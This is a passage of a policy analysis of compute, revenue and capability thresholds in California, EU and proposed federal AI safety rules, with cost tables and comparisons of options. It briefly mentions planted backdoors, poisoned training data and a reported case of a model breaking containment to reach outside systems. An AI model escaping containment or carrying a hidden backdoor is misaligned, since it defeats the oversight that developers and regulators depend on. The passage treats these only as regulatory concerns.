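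The predicted wall in pre-training now looks doubtful. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pre-training loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. So developers are still finding large gains in pre-training as well as in what comes after it.

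### What compute still predicts

Some of the same data support compute as a measure. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and the larger GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and scores ten points higher. In Anthropic's latest generation, Fable 5.2 has a larger pre-trained base than Opus 5.5, and both went through post-training in the same batch. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and a capability score of 179.4, compared with 0.243 and 177.4 for Opus 5.5. These comparisons come close to isolating the effect of model size, and the larger model is better in both, though only slightly in the second.

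Developers also behave as if compute matters. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of those chips serve customers, but Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, 机器之心 reports. Researchers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could keep every training run below 10^26 operations and still use many times that amount in a year.

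The causes of the sudden improvement at OpenAI are harder to separate. OpenAI credits it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. The acceleration may also be partly an illusion, since the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI tested its models on a fairly small amount of text.

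In any given month, the leading developers probably use broadly similar methods, and the one that uses much more compute will usually have the better model. A threshold set that month would pick out the most capable models fairly well. Three years later, the methods will have changed, and the same number of operations will produce a very different model. Methods can also differ between developers at the same time, because each keeps its best ones secret. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he admits that he can't see their figures. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 operations could cover a competitor's model and leave out an equally capable Claude.

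How much this matters in practice depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, as Nesov points out in his reply to backslashN. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the methods that became available in 2026 are three times as efficient, then matching it would still take 10^26 operations. His numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a threshold can lose much of its margin and still cover the most capable models for a while. On the same assumptions, another year of threefold progress would reduce the compute needed to match Fable 5 to about 3 × 10^25 operations.

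### More models covered, and more missed

A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies buy more computing power. If the projections cited in the summary of the Illinois law are right, more than 200 models will be above 10^26 by 2030. The EU's presumption of systemic risk, which starts at 10^25, would surely apply to many more.

Like Nesov's estimate for Opus, the projections are uncertain because few developers publish their training compute. Forecasters rely on outside estimates, which may be too high for efficient companies. If more developers can stay at the frontier with less than 10^26 operations per run, fewer models will pass the threshold than projected. Nesov nevertheless expects the largest runs to keep growing, and guesses that Anthropic's next one will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

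A worked case shows how a threshold can cover too many models and miss capable ones at the same time. Suppose the largest model today takes 10^27 operations. The largest runs then grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, and methods become three times as efficient each year. After three years:

- The largest run takes about 1.6 × 10^28 operations.
- A model trained with 2 × 10^26 is covered, although it uses about an eightieth of the compute of the largest one.
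- A model as capable as today's largest takes only 3.7 × 10^25, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't cover it.

Whether the threshold misclassifies the second model depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being ahead of other models, with abilities nobody has prepared for, a model so far behind the frontier deserves less attention, and a fixed threshold gradually becomes too low. But if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, the model isn't safe just because better ones exist. In that case a fixed threshold gradually becomes too high, because developers need less compute each year to produce the same ability.

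Defences can improve while other models catch up, which is a reason to worry less about those models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5 was launched. That is mildly reassuring about computer crime, where companies can repair a flaw once they know about it. It offers little evidence about biological weapons, where a defence such as a new vaccine may take much longer than the six or seven months by which open models trail closed ones in cyber.

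## Proposals to lower, combine or replace thresholds

The most direct way to cover capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is to lower the threshold, which would require changing only one number in SB 53. At 10^25, California's law would cover any model trained with enough compute for the EU to presume systemic risk, probably including many of the Claude models that McCandlish puts below 10^26.

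### A lower compute threshold

A tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about 2.1 years of progress at the threefold yearly rate discussed earlier, or 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. To keep covering the same ability at the slower rate, the legislature would have to cut the figure again, to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. The law would also cover more and more models as companies bought more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028.

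Whether small developers could afford to comply with a lower threshold depends on which duties it triggers. The table compares two hypothetical compliance costs with the cost of a training run that just reaches each threshold, at the chip rental prices used earlier. The compliance costs are $1 million for a testing and reporting programme, and $20,000 for one employee to spend a few weeks writing up what went into the model.

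| Threshold | Cost of the run | $1 million programme | $20,000 of paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million to $21 million | 5% to 7% of the run | About 0.1% |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million to $2.1 million | 48% to 71% | 1% to 1.4% |
| 10^23 FLOP | $139,000 to $208,000 | 5 to 7 times the run | 10% to 14% |

A full testing programme at 10^23 FLOP would put many small developers out of business, but a short written record probably wouldn't. This example follows Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb and suggests that a law could use several thresholds. It might require a record of the data at 10^23 FLOP, published tests at 10^25 and an outside audit at 10^26. The EU's two tiers already work in a similar way.

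Another argument is for raising the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, defends compute thresholds as a way to catch dangers that no model yet poses but a later one might, such as giving an amateur real help in building a biological weapon. Those abilities will probably appear first in the largest models, so if one generation of models turns out to be harmless, regulators can raise the threshold and watch the next. The article deliberately leaves open whether thresholds should later fall as the same abilities spread to smaller models.

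Spotting new dangers and tracking known ones require different thresholds. The first could cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, while the second would have to fall as methods improve.

### The dispute over 10^25

The lower figure has become the subject of a political argument in Washington, mostly between Anthropic and David Sacks. Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in September 2026.

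Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June and written mainly for the federal government, would cover a developer only if it builds models that take more than 10^25 operations to train and also passes a financial threshold. The developer would have to either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, a figure that would rise with inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

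A covered developer would publish a safety framework and, at least every six months, a report on the risks of its models. It would also publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and behaviour, whenever it released a materially more capable model or weakened its safeguards. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the risk report. A government agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year.

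When Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that the industry should control its pace, Sacks told them to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop pretending that they needed evaluators "to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier" (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). In October, a draft bill by Anthropic began circulating in Congress. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

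David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the 10^25 threshold is about a hundred times lower than the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. He warned that it could therefore impose costs that smaller firms and independent developers would find harder to absorb than rich laboratories would.

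This objection to the June framework mostly fails because of the size condition. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earns $40 million and spends $150 million on research would have no duties under it, and neither would an independent developer. EconoTimes doesn't mention the condition, and a reader who knew only the 10^25 figure would misjudge who is covered.

Sacks's September complaint is stronger. The company in the earlier example, with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would fall under the framework if at least a quarter of its revenue came from AI, even if its model was well behind the best ones. Anthropic would presumably reply that a model needn't be the best to be dangerous, and that such a company can afford the paperwork. Sacks's later comparison with 10^27 looks weaker given what McCandlish disclosed four days after it.

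It is less clear whether the October bill has the same size condition as the framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. That suggests the bill has the condition, but Cimino also said that it didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes the bill's provisions for blocking a model without mentioning a size test. If the drafters left the condition out, Sacks is right about the bill, since many well-funded start-ups could pay for a run of 10^25 operations.

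His worry about what might "eventually" happen also deserves an answer. Under the framework, an agency could help revise who is covered, and a later government might lower the financial thresholds. Anthropic wants procedural and judicial safeguards against such overreach but doesn't specify them in detail. A statutory minimum that the agency could not go below would address the worry more directly.

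### What a combined test leaves out

The framework's size condition protects small firms by exempting them from transparency duties. DeepSeek-V3 would fall below the compute threshold regardless of DeepSeek's revenue, as would the larger open model in the earlier calculation.

Because Anthropic's framework has a spending threshold as an alternative to revenue, the growing company in the earlier example would owe full disclosure in its third year, rather than its fifth as under SB 53. But in its second year, when it trains its first frontier model, it would owe nothing under the framework because it spends too little and has no revenue. SB 53 would impose its lighter duties that year.

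That gap would matter more if a federal law replaced the state laws. In June, Anthropic opposed replacing them unless the federal law met or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. The News reports that the October bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A federal law that combined the framework's size condition with this override could leave a young laboratory that has a very large model with fewer duties than it has today. Cimino said Anthropic planned to revise the override.

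A test that combines compute and revenue is designed to cover few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This estimate is shaky because the article also claims that no existing model had reached 10^26 operations. If so, those companies could only have qualified by planning a larger model. Lowering the compute threshold and keeping the revenue condition would probably add a few more large companies and a great many of their models.

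Legislators who want to reduce the burden on small firms without exempting them could use company size to decide how much a developer must disclose, rather than whether it must disclose anything. SB 53 does this for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The same arrangement at 10^25 would require a short report from a start-up and a full one from a rich company.

### Stopping just short

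Any threshold rewards developers for staying below it. How strong the temptation is depends on how much a developer must give up.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power of −0.05. A company that cut a planned run by a tenth, from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25, would raise its model's error by about 0.5%, which customers might never notice, and save $15 million to $23 million in chip rent. Cutting a run from 5 × 10^26 to just under 10^26 would raise the error by about 8%, a large disadvantage in a competitive market. Thresholds should therefore mostly change the size of runs that were already planned to be close to them.

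A developer can also shift compute to uses that the law doesn't count. California excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, so a company could use more compute to generate data with a teacher model and less to train the student model on it. It could also train a model for less time and have the finished model reason for longer. Developers commonly use these techniques for good commercial reasons, so it is hard to prove that anyone chose them to avoid a law.

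Companies can also avoid financial thresholds. A company nearing $500 million in AI revenue might describe some of it as consulting, or book a contract in January instead of December. If a law covers only developers that meet two conditions, a developer can avoid it by failing either one. The California ballot measure, which requires meeting any two of six conditions, is harder to avoid because a company that kept its training runs small could still be covered through its valuation and research spending.

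Nobody seems to have published evidence that a developer has kept a model below a threshold to avoid disclosure. McCandlish attributes Anthropic's small compute totals to efficient methods, and a company trying to escape the rules would be unlikely to campaign for a lower threshold. But outsiders would struggle to detect the practice, since most developers keep their compute totals private. Even the independent evaluators in Anthropic's framework would have to keep a model's size confidential.

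The European Commission can detect threshold avoidance more easily than American regulators, because it receives compute estimates that could show whether training runs were clustering at 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold. American regulators would need a similar confidential notice. Adding fewer duties at each threshold would also discourage avoidance, because a developer has little reason to avoid a threshold that triggers only a few pages of extra work.

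### Testing what a model can do

Compute is only a stand-in for capability, so a law could measure capability instead. Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

An article in Transformer argues against evaluating every model. Without an initial filter, start-ups would pay for thousands of evaluations to catch a few models that a compute threshold would have missed. The article gives no price for an evaluation, so it's hard to say how many start-ups would struggle to pay, but it's clear enough that their costs would rise.

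A cheaper version would filter models with ordinary benchmarks, which most developers already run to advertise their models. Any model that scored above a set level would need the expensive tests. Some versions of SB 1047 had a related clause that covered any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but says fudges are sometimes necessary in a fast-moving industry. With this clause, legislators would not have had to amend the law as methods improved. But like any capability test, it can only be applied to a finished model, and a developer could avoid coverage by leaving out the benchmarks on which its model did best.

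On 30 November OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for common standards under which a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing the next capability threshold. Under OpenAI's proposal, capability would be measured partly by perplexity, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss.

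Developers can track perplexity throughout a training run, unlike a benchmark score, and it reflects improvements in methods. But it doesn't capture changes made after pre-training. By Kaplan's published figures, a threshold at a loss of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable o3, and a threshold at a capability score of 140 would have done the reverse. Regulators would also need every company to use the same test text and keep it out of its training data. These limits are presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity.

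Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline on the same day. Portfolio reports that he would require risk assessments even for models that a company uses only internally. He would also let the authorities stop training or deployment above certain capability thresholds if safety assurances were missing, even if they had not identified an immediate threat. He suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop further ones.

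Both proposals restrain the most advanced models using capability thresholds, which need strong evidence. Neither would do much to help anyone find a backdoor in a start-up's second model.

In July 2025, a California Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require developers to publish their own capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. These thresholds gave readers a way to judge covered models but did not affect which models were covered.

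### Letting a regulator choose

An American law could copy the EU's power to designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. A regulator could then extend the duties to a small model that turned out to be unusually capable, without burdening the developers of every other model of the same size.

Before officials can designate a model, they have to notice it. They might hear of it from benchmark results, download counts or an incident, but all of these come after release. If the developer has published the parameters, thousands of people may have copies by the time officials designate the model. An order could require the developer to test the model and document its data from then on, but the developer couldn't supply records it never kept. A designation power would therefore work much better alongside a basic record-keeping rule for all developers.

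Designation by an official also makes the law less predictable, because a developer can't calculate whether its model will be picked. An administration could use the power against a company it disliked, or spare one it favoured. To address a similar danger in enforcement, Anthropic's framework requires the agency to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards and gives developers that object a fast route to court. The same protections would suit designation.

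An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a related power, but lawmakers removed it. A compromise would let a regulator add classes of model, such as any open model that matches a covered one on agreed tests. Each addition would lapse after a year or two unless the legislature confirmed it.

### Incident reports from developers of every size

A duty to report serious incidents could apply to every developer with little burden, because a firm with no incidents has nothing to file. At present, if a backdoor caused a small company's agent to run an attacker's program on a customer's computer, the laws in California, New York and Illinois would not require the company to tell anyone unless a frontier model was involved.

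The definition of an incident needs as much attention as the size of the developer. The Hugging Face break-in went unreported under SB 53 because nobody was hurt. Anthropic's June framework drops the injury requirement for theft of a model's parameters but keeps it for loss of control. Cimino says the October bill goes further by requiring a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which seems to describe the Hugging Face case.

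To help with early flaws, the list would also have to include discoveries of planted training data or model backdoors. Other developers may have used the same data, and a quick warning would let them check. California's anonymised annual summaries would come too late to warn developers about a poisoned web collection. A useful system would give other developers the dataset's name within days, while keeping the reporting company's name confidential if necessary.

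Requiring developers of all sizes to report incidents would give officials more reports to read. If 2,000 small developers each filed five a year, that would add 10,000, most of them trivial. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, lists how to sort incident information as one of the design choices that California must make early, and this requirement would make that choice harder.

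Open models raise another difficulty because a developer that has published the parameters may never learn what happens on other people's computers. The law would have to put part of the reporting duty on the companies that run the model for customers. Reports of any kind also come only after something has gone wrong or someone has found a flaw.

### Data disclosure without a size test

California already has a disclosure law with no compute, revenue or spending threshold. Since January 2026, AB 2013 has applied to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public in the state, or substantially modifies one, with a few exemptions for purposes such as aircraft operation and national defence. The developer must post a high-level summary of the training data on its website. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how much data they contain, how the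 developer cleaned it, when it was collected, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

AB 2013 requires a start-up whose model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train to publish a summary of the data used to train it, even though the start-up has no duties under SB 53. The requirement also covers a company whose model took a hundredth of that compute. AB 2013 is the only California rule that both applies to a young developer's first public model and concerns the stage at which poisoned data gets in.

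California's summary requirement is still a weak tool for finding flaws. Like the EU's summary, California's won't reveal a few pages planted in the training data. The duty begins at public release, so it doesn't apply to a small model that a company uses only to filter data for a larger one. People who assemble a dataset and release it for others to train on don't have to publish anything unless they also offer an AI system. The statute has no penalty of its own and doesn't require anyone to check the summaries. The summaries also don't show what a model can do, so a capable small model looks much like a harmless one.

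The disclosure would be more useful if developers also named the model they started from and any model whose output they trained on. At present, they only have to say whether they used synthetic data, not which model generated it.

Developers could also keep a private list of fingerprints of everything they trained on. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a page's text, and the same text always gives the same code. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints of 15 billion pages would take up 480 gigabytes, which costs around $10 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. If someone later found a poisoned page, the developer could check whether it was on the list without publishing anything that would help an attacker. The method finds only exact copies, because changing one character of a page changes its code, so developers would need to fingerprint pages both before and after cleaning.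 But it costs so little that a size threshold would hardly be necessary.

### What California recommended in November

Governor Newsom's review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is the most ambitious official proposal so far. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies AI regulation.

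Public descriptions of the review differ on which companies it would cover. The Governor of California's announcement promises state standards "that all AI companies must follow", along with independent testing. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, says the baseline requirements would apply to major developers of advanced models. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, from the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, likewise describes continuous outside evaluation as a duty for large developers.

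The narrower reading is more plausible, at least for the testing. Continuous independent evaluation of every start-up in California would be very expensive and would need far more auditors than exist. But if the legislature limits the duties to "major" developers, it will have to define "major", and the obvious choice is to reuse the existing thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The review would then help a lot with timing but very little with small models.

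CalMatters reports that one recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to build other AI systems. The state could then limit that computing. The measure would count a company's activity over time instead of one model's training, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping each training run below 10^26 operations.

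The review also recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. At a state senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Two laws that Newsom signed in September support this part of the plan. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Compulsory audits are only a recommendation.

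*Trust but Verify*, published eight days before the announcement, is more cautious. It lists which companies to cover among the first choices in carrying out SB 53, and warns that such choices will shape how California manages risk for years. Its main concern is that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. That is a good argument for transparency, but the evidence will come almost entirely from developers of very large models, and a state that collects nothing about smaller models won't learn whether it was right to exclude them.

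None of the November recommendations is law. The legislature can take up bills once it returns on 7 December. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin adds that the Assembly's speaker calls AI safety a top priority and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. He has also heard in Washington that Congress is very unlikely to override state AI laws before its current session ends.

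### How the options compare

The ratings in the table are judgements, and another drafter could rate several of the rules differently. A rule rates well on early data choices if it leaves a record of what went into a model. It rates well on young developers if it applies before a company has much revenue.

| Option | Early data choices | Young developers | Capable low-compute models | Cost to small firms |
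|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^25, no size condition | Poor, unless the duty covers data | Partial: only those that can afford a $14 million run | Partial, for a year or two | Moderate |
| 10^25 combined with high revenue or research spending | Poor | Poor until they grow | Partial: large companies only | None directly |
| Capability tests for every model | Poor: results come after training | Good | Good for known dangers, poor for hidden behaviour | High |
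| Designation by a regulator | Poor without existing records | Partial | Partial: officials must notice the model | Low for most, unpredictable for a few |
| Incident reports at any size | Partial, if discovered data poisoning counts | Good, once something goes wrong | Good, once something goes wrong | Low |
| Data disclosure without a size test, as in AB 2013 | Good as a record, poor at detecting flaws | Good from the first public release | Poor: describes data, not abilities | Low |
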